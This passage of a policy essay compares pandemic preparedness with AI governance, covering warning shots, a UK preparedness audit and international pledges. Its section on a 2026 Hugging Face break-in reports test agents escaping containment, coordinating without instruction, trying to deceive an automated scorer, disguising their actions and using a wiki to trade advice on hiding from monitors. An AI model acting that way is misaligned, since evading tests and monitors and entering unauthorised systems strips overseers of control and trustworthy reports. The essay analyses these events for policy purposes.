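Sincerity is still weak evidence about the size of the risk. People who fear AI may be more likely to join a company that talks about safety, and colleagues can persuade one another, as Britain's pandemic advisers did. Narayan, the AI minister, held roughly this view, saying that governments had to take worried laboratory staff seriously but that concluding the danger was existential required "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic. The useful response to a sincere insider is to ask for evidence that outsiders can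 examine, which gives governments another reason to want legal access to the models.

### Closer precedents than pandemics

Commercial opposition played only a small part in pandemic preparedness, so other industries may be a better guide to what will happen to AI rules. Campaign Legal Center compares AI companies to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. Tobacco, fossil fuels and finance have longer records, and each suggests a different outcome.

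Tobacco companies knew that smoking was dangerous and publicly denied it for decades. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. If AI followed this path, companies would fund efforts to cast doubt on the harm, and strong rules would arrive a generation late, after lawsuits had exposed internal documents. The comparison fits AI poorly so far, because several AI companies publicly accept that their products could be dangerous, and because the worst harms lie in the future, so there are no hospital records to dispute.

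Fossil fuels are a closer comparison to AI because almost everyone uses them and states fear falling behind if they act alone. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. If AI follows this precedent, countries will make ambitious international declarations, enforce them weakly, and make the most progress where a safer technology becomes cheap. But far fewer companies control AI, which should make an agreement easier to monitor.

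Finance is probably the closest of the three to AI. Banks can move business abroad, regulators depend on them for information, and governments want the jobs and taxes. Before 2008, London and New York competed partly through light regulation. After the crash, Congress passed a long and demanding law in 2010, then relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, collapsed in 2023. If AI followed this precedent, governments would do little before a serious accident, then pass detailed rules that companies helped to write, and loosen them once memory of the accident faded.

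Finance also provides an answer to Reynolds. In 1987 the United States and Britain, which had the two most important financial centres, agreed on common capital requirements for banks. Other leading countries joined them in an international accord the following year, partly because their banks needed access to New York and London. Two countries were enough to start this process, though one could not have done it alone. For AI, the equivalent pair would be the United States and China, which trust each other much less than the United States and Britain did.

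Governments could rescue the banks in the 2008 financial crisis and write better rules afterwards, but they might have no chance to recover and improve the rules after a severe loss of control over AI.

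## Reading AI incidents as warnings

If a severe loss of control over AI might leave no chance to write better rules afterwards, governments have to learn from smaller events. Many people in AI safety are counting on governments to learn from a warning shot, a limited harmful event or near miss that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action. Several outbreaks before 2020 could have served as warning shots for COVID-19, and an incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may be one for AI.

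### What makes an event a warning

Governments are more likely to act on an event if people can see the harm, know what caused it, understand how it points to something worse, and have a response ready to adopt. Protecting the ozone layer is a standard success story. Scientists warned from 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy it, but the industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 researchers reported a hole over Antarctica. By then the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer of the chemicals, had substitutes to sell. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

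The essayist Gwern thinks people who wait for such a moment misunderstand what a warning shot is. He calls it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot does little harm, almost by definition, so observers can see it as a narrow escape or as evidence that the danger is overblown, depending on how worried they are. His example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which threatened some users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. People disagree about the near misses of the Cold War in the same way.

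The cause of an incident may also be unclear while the public is still following it. A campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and starts killing patients. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators connected the deaths, much of the public would have lost interest.

### SARS, MERS, swine influenza and Ebola

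South Korea is a useful comparison because it faced two coronaviruses before COVID-19. In 2003 it had three cases of SARS and no deaths. It set up a disease control agency the next year, but was badly unprepared when a traveller brought MERS into the country in 2015. The virus spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, which is largely why the country could test so widely in early 2020.

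| Outbreak | Governments that prepared | Governments it reassured |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | Taiwan, Singapore and, for a while, Canada, where people died | The UK, which had four cases and no deaths |
| Influenza, 2009 | Few | The UK and the US, where it proved milder than feared |
| Ebola, 2014–2016 | The US, which created a White House unit and closed it in 2018 | Most other rich countries, which saw few cases or none |
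| MERS, 2015 | South Korea | The UK, which rehearsed an outbreak but assigned none of the resulting actions |

Governments mostly prepared when an outbreak killed people at home and exposed a particular failure, and were mostly reassured when the deaths were elsewhere or the disease was mild. The 2009 influenza pandemic may even have left the United States worse prepared, because the country used up much of its national stock of N95 masks and did not replace most of what it used.

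This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and preparations don't always last. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, Ontario bought about 55 million N95 masks, then let most of them expire. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that an AI incident at an American company will make other governments prepare.

### What COVID-19 changed for the next pandemic

COVID-19 killed people in almost every country and exposed failures in most of them, so it should have been a very strong warning. It did change some things. Companies can now design and make vaccines much faster, Britain has a new pandemic strategy, and in 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. But the agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

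Funding has been harder to sustain. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, and Congress did not provide it. The European Union created a health emergency authority, whose annual budget fell from about €1.3 billion in 2022 to about €360 million in 2025.

In *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*, Peter (2025) put that question to an online forum and received two plausible answers. The researcher David Manheim said that global health organisations were so busy trying to stop the virus that they did not look beyond it until about mid-2021, and that the political opportunity had passed by the time anyone worked seriously on a treaty. Another participant had heard from people closer to the US government that officials were tired of the subject, had already spent huge sums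 on COVID-19, and had other priorities waiting.

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, adds that people disputed where the virus came from, distrusted experts and could blame particular countries. It contrasts the pandemic with the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which hit all the major economies at once and which regulators understood well enough to act on.

Attention to pandemics has faded too. The BCI, a professional body for people who plan how organisations will cope with disruption, asked practitioners about their main concerns for the next five to ten years. Only 3.4% named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern, according to its *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), while cybersecurity, climate and AI came top. In the same summer, the British register again rated a pandemic among the country's most severe risks. The survey figure measures attention, not preparation,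 since a practitioner may have a good pandemic plan and worry more about something else. But it is very low for people whose job is to think about emergencies, only a few years after the last pandemic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them with reduced safeguards in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them worked together on the attack, though no person had told them to.

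The known damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face thought that the agents wanted the answers to their test, which would have been a familiar kind of cheating on an unusual scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents already had a way to work out the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the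 scorer so that they could deceive it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version of the scorer in use made no such check, so these efforts did not improve the agents' scores.

What an incident shows depends on the agent's motive. An agent that steals answers is evading a test, but one that tries to fool its examiner is working against supervision itself. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained signs that agents had disguised what they were doing. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but people might need the same records to find out what an agent had done.

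METR's conclusion rests on six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI's offices. The company limited their investigation to roughly the week of the break-in, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compares this to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, adds that groups such as METR depend on the companies for access and may hesitate to upset them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for fuller independent investigations and acknowledges that each could take weeks or months.

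### Four ways to read it

OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". It promised stronger safeguards and said it would slow the development of new capabilities when necessary. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, agreed with the label in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes an even more serious view in her personal account. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to AI systems taking over. She expects agents to be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within about six months of the report. She also doubts that people will get another warning this clear, because later agents may conceal their actions better. Her forecast depends on agents' goals and deceptiveness making another jump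 as large as the last one. The report's evidence that agents were already trying to disguise their actions gives it some support.

Critics of OpenAI blame the company more than the technology. One, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, says the real story is that OpenAI ran models with weak safeguards and poor monitoring. Timnit Gebru, who directs an AI research institute, told Combs (2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*) that OpenAI played down the incident by calling its dealings with the victim a partnership.

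Sceptics doubt that the incident reveals a new kind of danger. Their crudest claim, that it was a marketing stunt, is hard to believe because OpenAI took days to notice what its models were doing and law enforcement became involved, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out. Lawfare argues more plausibly that the break-in was real but OpenAI turned it to its advantage, since a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988. The worm led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, and the think tank says people should even welcome such incidents.

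These readings differ less about the facts than about what would fix the problem. Better test environments would be enough if OpenAI was unusually careless, but containment will get harder with each generation if capable agents tend to behave this way. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, partly agrees with both readings. He thinks better planning could have limited the breach, but also that models are now powerful enough for a failed test to do real damage. Evidence from other companies would help settle the question, and there is a little. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that one company's carelessness explains everything.

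### What followed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but the leaders in charge did not know how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed.

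In September reporters revealed another escape, which had begun before the break-in. OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German wiki for about two months to swap advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. Nolan reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, and that when the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

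By then OpenAI had released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the warning shot. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter that OpenAI itself had described Astra as "less monitorable". OpenAI had also taken costly precautions, including locking away the model most responsible for the break-in and delaying some training, but it evidently did not think the warning required it to hold back Astra.

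California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the case concerned a problem for "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a reasonable defence against being singled out, but it also implies that other major labs face the same danger.

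The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a company worth nearly $1 trillion. But courts can count violations in other ways. Xinhua reports that the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

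### Whether warning shots change policy

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in 2022 that events like this would change little. After COVID-19 began, he had urged colleagues to treat biological risk as a practice run for AI, but by his account the effort achieved almost nothing. If governments could not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous just after a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, he saw little hope that they would restrain AI. A few scientists wanted the virus research and no large industry depended on it, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

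Others replied that he was generalising from one case. Governments had acted quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fixed old software before the year 2000, and paid to track asteroids although none had hit a city. A British participant had found ministers quite receptive during the pandemic. Soares's test is also slightly out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous virus research until a stricter policy was ready, though the order came five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country.

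The counterexamples show that governments can act, but most had advantages that AI lacks. NASA set out in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and had done so by about 2011. The work was cheap and no industry opposed it. Chernobyl led to two international conventions within five months, because fallout had crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted. But the conventions dealt with notifying other countries and helping after an accident, a much smaller step than halting reactor construction. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating but produced only a non-binding plan. Strong reactions can also be bad ones, as the heavy spending on airport security after 2001 suggests.

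A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do much better than they ever have. That is true if the goal is a worldwide halt to AI development, but less so for a rule requiring companies to report escapes, which is closer in scale to the Chernobyl conventions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a response would be enough.

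Chatham House describes a closer precedent for the Hugging Face incident, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reformed how it manages cyber emergencies, but international rules changed little because no institution was responsible for them.

AI governance researchers who favour a halt have recently tried to grade types of AI incident by how likely they are to change policy. They ask whether an incident is likely, whether it would come early enough to matter, and whether it would be shocking, sudden and unexpected. They also ask whether people would attribute it to AI and whether it would turn them against further development. They conclude that it may well be that no incident would produce an adequate response. A pandemic started with AI's help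 would be shocking, but investigators might never prove AI's role. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but companies would sell AI as the defence.

Their last criterion suits people who want AI development to stop. A planner who wanted water companies to install manual backups would count an attack as a useful warning if it led them to do so, even if it also increased spending on AI. The table instead uses the four conditions from the start of this section.

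| Event | Visible harm | Clear cause | Clear link to a larger danger | Response ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for notification and aid |
| COVID-19, as a warning of later pandemics | Yes | The virus yes, its origin no | Yes | Partly |
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Yes | Doubtful | Disputed | Partly |
| AI-enabled attack on a power grid | Yes | Probably | Weak, since it looks like other cyberattacks | Yes, for cyber defence |
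| Hugging Face, 2026 | Little | Yes | Disputed | Little |

In the AI events that would do the most visible harm, AI's role is hardest to prove or easiest to treat as ordinary crime. The cause of the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, is unusually clear, but few people outside the industry had any reason to notice the damage.

### Agreeing on the warning beforehand

If calling an incident a warning shot is a conclusion, people can agree in advance on what would justify it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI agents will prove very hard to control. After an agent escapes, she decides that the chance of an escape was 60% if agents are that hard to control and 50% if they are not. Her estimate should then rise only to 12%. But if she had written down 60% and 5% before the escape, her estimate should rise to 57%. Writing the prediction down makes it harder for her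 to decide afterwards that she had expected an escape either way.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a scheme of this kind in February 2026, five months before the break-in. The scheme borrows "indications and warning" from military intelligence, where analysts list observable signs of an attack and watch for them. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels of severity for loss of control. The signs tend to appear first in research settings, then in products, and finally across whole systems. At level 3, several signs may occur together, but people can still reverse the situation. At level 4, people may be losing that ability, and the AI system may be hiding its actions or working against its safeguards.

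The Hugging Face incident would be hard to place on this scale. The agents concealed some of their actions and did some real harm, which suggests level 4, but OpenAI stopped them once it noticed, which suggests level 3. IST treats reversibility as the deciding factor, so level 3 is probably right, but a company facing a lawsuit might argue for level 2. Someone outside the company therefore has to assign the level. Each level also needs a required action. For example, if agents under test enter another organisation's systems, the developer might have to suspend similar tests until outside investigators have found the cause.

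In June 2009, the World Health Organization declared swine influenza to be in the top phase of a six-phase pandemic scale agreed in advance. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was, so the highest alert went to a mild disease, and critics accused the organisation of exaggerating. An AI scale based on the number of escapes, and not on what the escaped agents could do, might lose credibility in the same way.

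Any such scale also depends on people hearing about incidents, including those that did no harm. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential national system for reporting near misses. OpenAI's early signs did not reach all the right people inside the company, and other developers could not learn from them.

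The law covers little of this. The EU requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or two days for the worst, but an escape that causes no harm might not count as serious. Nolan quotes the head of an AI watchdog as saying that American transparency laws would not have covered OpenAI's incidents. British officials are only considering how organisations might report near misses.

California's lawsuit makes a reporting system harder to design. Its figure of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told investigators, so other companies may conclude that keeping fewer records is safer. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by offering pilots who report promptly some protection from penalties, except for crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. AI companies could get similar protection for near misses they report quickly, and lose it for any they hide.

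## Checking whether a warning has led to preparation

A system for reporting near misses is useful only if somebody acts on the reports. British officials learned a great deal from Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but acted on little of it, even though the national risk register kept listing a pandemic among the country's most serious risks. Anyone who relies on a register entry therefore needs a way to check what has been done to prepare for that risk.

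### Eight checks

The procedure below checks preparation for one risk as of one date. For each check, the auditor looks for evidence that existed by that date, such as a plan, a budget, a law or the record of an exercise, and marks the check as done, promised or missing. The auditor should write down the exact verb used in each promise, because a promise to "explore" or "look at" a measure is only a promise to think about it.

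The checks are based on the failures Hallett found and her ten recommendations, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists with their deadlines. A government can appear to pass any check without being better prepared, so each one includes an example of false compliance.

1. Is there more than one scenario? British planners had a severe influenza pandemic and a very small outbreak of anything else, and COVID-19 was neither. The Inquiry asked for a wider range of scenarios for each risk. Three sizes of influenza pandemic would not pass, because all three would share the same mistake about the virus.

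2. Does one named body have to answer for the risk? Nobody took charge of the actions from Exercise Alice. The Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead on emergencies that affect the whole of society, and to take unsolved problems to ministers. A large committee can look like an owner, so the auditor should ask who would have to explain an unfinished task to parliament.

3. Are the measures specific? The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) gives the lack of a testing and tracing system that could expand quickly as a vital example of what went wrong. A specific measure has a quantity and a date, such as enough laboratories to test 100,000 people a day within a month. "Strengthening resilience" has neither.

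4. Is there money for those measures? The Inquiry asked each government to publish a comparison between the cost of accepting a risk and the cost of reducing it. Officials can make a budget look larger by announcing it twice, by quoting a maximum, or by counting money meant for something else.

5. Do the legal powers exist? The link to the Inquiry is looser here. It recommended a strategy that sets out possible responses and says who is responsible for them, which is of little use if those people have no authority to act. A bill before parliament is not yet a power, and a power over British companies may not reach a foreign one.

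6. Has anyone rehearsed the plan? The Inquiry found that the 2011 pandemic strategy was "never in fact properly tested", and wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. A plan that nobody has tested is the plainest case of false compliance. An exercise that covers only what the plan already handles is harder to spot.

7. Has the government published the lessons and said who will act on them? Peters reported in the local government magazine *The MJ* that Whitehall had kept the lessons of Exercise Cygnus secret from councils. The Inquiry wants a public report within three months of each exercise, and within six months an action plan that says who will take each step. A list of lessons with no names beside them fails.

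8. Has anyone independent challenged the plan? Because of the groupthink she found, Hallett recommended red teams from outside the civil service. An internal review fails this check, and so may an outside panel if the department under review chooses its members.

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because the first five checks cover what a government has and the last three cover how it discovers that what it has is inadequate. A country that passes only the first five may be wrongly confident that it is prepared.

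### The audit applied to 2019 and 2026

The table applies the checks to Britain's preparation for a pandemic, as of the end of 2019, and for advanced AI, as of December 2026. The AI column mainly covers loss of control, because cyberattacks already have their own register entries.

| Check | Pandemic, 2019 | Advanced AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one scenario | Partly done: nothing between severe influenza and a tiny outbreak | Partly done: five general futures, but no published emergency scenario |
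| Named owner | Done: Department of Health | Missing for loss of control |
| Specific measures | Partly done: influenza stockpiles, but no mass testing | Partly done: over 1,000 weaknesses found in government systems; work on AI agent incidents only begun |
| Money | Partly done: stockpiles, but little spare capacity | Partly done: testing, research and cyber defence, but no published sum for responding to a loss of control |
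| Legal powers | Mostly done: public health law and a draft influenza bill | Promised: ministers will explore changes to a bill |
| Rehearsal | Partly done: influenza and MERS, never mass testing or a lockdown | Missing: no announced exercise |
| Published follow-up | Missing | Promised: officials will look at near-miss reporting |
| Independent challenge | Missing | Promised: outside panels, for major emergencies in general |

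A lenient auditor in 2019 would have given the UK credit on six of the eight checks, which fits its second place in the Global Health Security Index. The UK clearly failed the other two, which helps to explain why it never fully met some of the six. Exercise Cygnus had found the gaps, but The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that by 2019 the follow-up programme was two years behind schedule, and that planning for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further. No outside body could object to the delays. Some of the preparation proved useful. Ministers imposed the lockdown under a public health act of 1984, and the emergency law they rushed through parliament in March 2020 drew on the influenza bill.

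In the AI column, the verbs in the Cabinet Office announcement of 12 October 2026 show how far each measure had progressed. The only finished work it reported was the two pilots, which used frontier AI to find the weaknesses counted in the table. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute had started looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, expressly including loss of control, and would look at how to identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office described all this as "first steps on a longer journey", and eight weeks is too short to expect a finished law.

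Repairing the thousand weaknesses is a real achievement, but the count doesn't show how many remain. About six weeks after the announcement, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Victims may have been looking harder for signs of AI, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

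The bill would have done little for the department that was attacked. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage IT for others, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should apply to the government's own services. The same account of the bill does not mention loss of control, which the Cabinet Office had linked to the bill seven weeks earlier. An auditor should ask whether the government is still pursuing that proposal.

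Much more money is available than there was for pandemics. The £500 million in the November Budget came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Alignment Project, the AI research fund that Narayan cited in March, will distribute up to £27 million. That research might prevent an emergency, but it would not help a hospital through one.

The lack of a rehearsal is the most serious gap, and probably the easiest to fill. Neither the October measures nor Burnham's November announcement includes an exercise in which an AI system escapes control. The government plans a national exercise in 2027 for its Home Defence Programme, but that will rehearse a conflict. Officials may have held a private exercise on AI, but that would repeat the mistake they made with Cygnus, because councils and hospitals can't learn from an exercise they don't know about. A first rehearsal wouldn't require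 a new law or agreement on how likely such an escape is. To hold one, officials would have to write a scenario and decide who should chair the meeting, which would make progress on the first two checks.

The existing AI scenarios are better suited to planning a ten-year policy than to handling the first day of an emergency. The Government Office for Science offers them as a structured way to explore "plausible AI futures" (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

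Independent challenge is easy to misjudge because the AI Security Institute looks independent but is part of the government. The institute can also have incidents of its own. Narayan listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported AI agents exceeding their operators' intentions over the summer.

On this evidence, preparation for a loss of control over AI in 2026 is behind pandemic preparation in 2019 on ownership, legal powers and rehearsal. The comparison is a little unfair, because Britain had published a pandemic entry for eleven years by 2019, while ministers have spoken this plainly about AI for only a few months. Most of the AI promises should be due within a year or so, so a second audit would be more informative than the first. Narayan also cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably finish had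 been doubling every five months. An audit of AI preparations therefore goes out of date sooner than one of pandemic preparations, and the second should come soon.

### Whether Britain learned from COVID-19

Hallett published the Inquiry's recommendations in July 2024. The response to them shows how a government behaves after a disaster has proved its plans inadequate, when its reasons to improve are about as strong as they ever get. The table covers the recommendations most relevant to the eight checks and relies mainly on the Cabinet Office's progress report, published two years later.

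| Recommendation | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office leads on whole-society emergencies; end the lead-department model for them | None | Partly done: stronger Cabinet Office, but lead departments remain |
| Assess a range of scenarios | None | Promised: changes to the method from 2027 |
| One UK-wide strategy for major emergencies | None | Partly done: a pandemic strategy and a general action plan |
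| UK-wide pandemic exercise | Every three years | Done: Exercise Pegasus |
| Publish a report on each exercise | Within three months | Late: promised for winter 2026 |
| Red teams from outside the civil service | None | Partly done: a challenge team within government |
| Independent statutory body | Interim body by July 2025 | Missing: a pilot of outside panels instead |

Exercise Pegasus is the best evidence that the government has learned, because officials used its initial findings in the pandemic strategy they published in March 2026. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Over three main days it involved government departments, the devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses, charities and academics.

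The full report is late, however. The exercise must have ended before the strategy appeared, so a report published within three months would have come out by June 2026. Even so, this is an improvement on Cygnus, whose report the government did not publish until October 2020, four years after the exercise and well into the pandemic.

Other changes address particular criticisms. The pandemic scenario no longer assumes influenza, and officials now plan for all five routes by which a disease can spread. NHS Providers noted the Inquiry's concern that ministers often had no specialised training in emergencies. Since 2023 the Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants, and ministers from several departments, in crisis management.

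The government has made the least progress on letting outsiders judge it. Its red team reviews an internal assessment, whereas Hallett wanted people from outside. Instead of a statutory body, the government has developed a programme of independent panels for the most severe emergencies. It tried the programme once, in December 2025, and has not yet fully launched it. The Cabinet Office would convene the panels, and ministers could drop them without asking parliament. In November 2026 Baroness Coussins, who chairs the National Resilience Committee, said the government "appears complacent". Her committee was still asking for a single national resilience strategy.

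Ministers chose to keep lead departments and could turn out to be right, so not every gap is a failure to learn. But the pattern is discouraging for AI. After more than 225,000 deaths, the government readily held an exercise and wrote a new strategy, but it still hasn't created a body that could publicly say the strategy was inadequate. Without pressure from parliament, AI preparations will probably develop in the same order, with exercises and strategies coming before any body that can publicly criticise them.

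### What a loss-of-control entry could contain

Officials who wanted to write an AI entry could draw on proposals on preparing for loss of control from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions of loss of control differ even on whether people could regain control afterwards. They warn that without a workable definition, officials may raise false alarms over small events and miss early signs of large ones.

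They rated twelve scenarios from earlier research on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They derived three degrees of loss of control from these ratings. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

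The middle category, bounded events, is the most useful for a national register, because such events need a national plan and the plan can still help. Companies and their regulators can handle most deviations without one. Emergency services can do nothing about extinction, so only prevention is worthwhile for the strict kind.

Stix and colleagues also suggest measures that don't depend on predicting what a model can do. Organisations would examine where they use an AI system, which resources it can access and what they have authorised it to do, and would restrict all three to what the task requires. For example, a water company could ask whether an AI system that forecasts demand needs any connection to the pumps. Governments would study how particular disasters might unfold, publish policies on which uses are acceptable, and write emergency plans that officials can easily carry out. Most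 of these measures could be included in the third check.

Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any scenario is, and they say that the boundaries between their categories are inexact. They also expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access over time, which is the opposite of what they recommend. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had given them permission to use, so a policy on permissions is only as effective as the technical barriers that enforce it.

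### Promises between governments

International action does worse on the same checks, though some of it is very new. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

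The shared alerts come closest to a specific measure. To count as done, they would need an agreed definition of a serious incident, a contact in each country and company who answers at any hour, and a test message to show that the system works. Outside testing could provide some independent scrutiny, but the phrase "where appropriate" appears to let the signatories decide when it applies. There are also no deadlines, so nobody can show that a signatory is late.

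Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request has a deadline, unlike the Paris Call, but he cannot compel any country to meet it, and for now it is only a warning and a request that others prepare.

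Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. He has proposed that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and that AI should serve the public good. He told MPs that those experts might work inside the AI companies. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

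*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) dates the Manchester summit to November 2027, the month Guterres's year ends. Governments can achieve something modest in a year, given that they agreed two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. An auditor in December 2027 should look for a working alert system before giving credit for another declaration.

### The case that governments will do too much

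Some people instead think that governments overreacted to COVID-19 and will now do the same with AI. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026), the American columnist Gary Bauer accepts that both dangers are real, but argues that Democrats used the virus as an excuse for lockdowns and were exaggerating the danger of AI to damage the economy before the midterm elections. He adds that slowing down would help China. His account of people's motives is weak, because the head of MI5 and a British prime minister have given similar warnings and neither had anything to gain from an American election.

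The argument doesn't depend on his politics, though. Lockdowns were extremely expensive, and long school closures harmed children who were at little risk from the disease. Some precautions also continued after the evidence no longer supported them. Many organisations, for example, kept disinfecting surfaces long after scientists had concluded that the virus spread mainly through the air. Frightened governments can do a lot of damage, and they find it hard to drop a measure once they have told the public it is essential.

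Early rules may also guard against the wrong danger. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Britain also acted early before COVID-19, but much of what it did was to prepare for influenza. This complicates the use of the pandemic as a reason to act early on AI.

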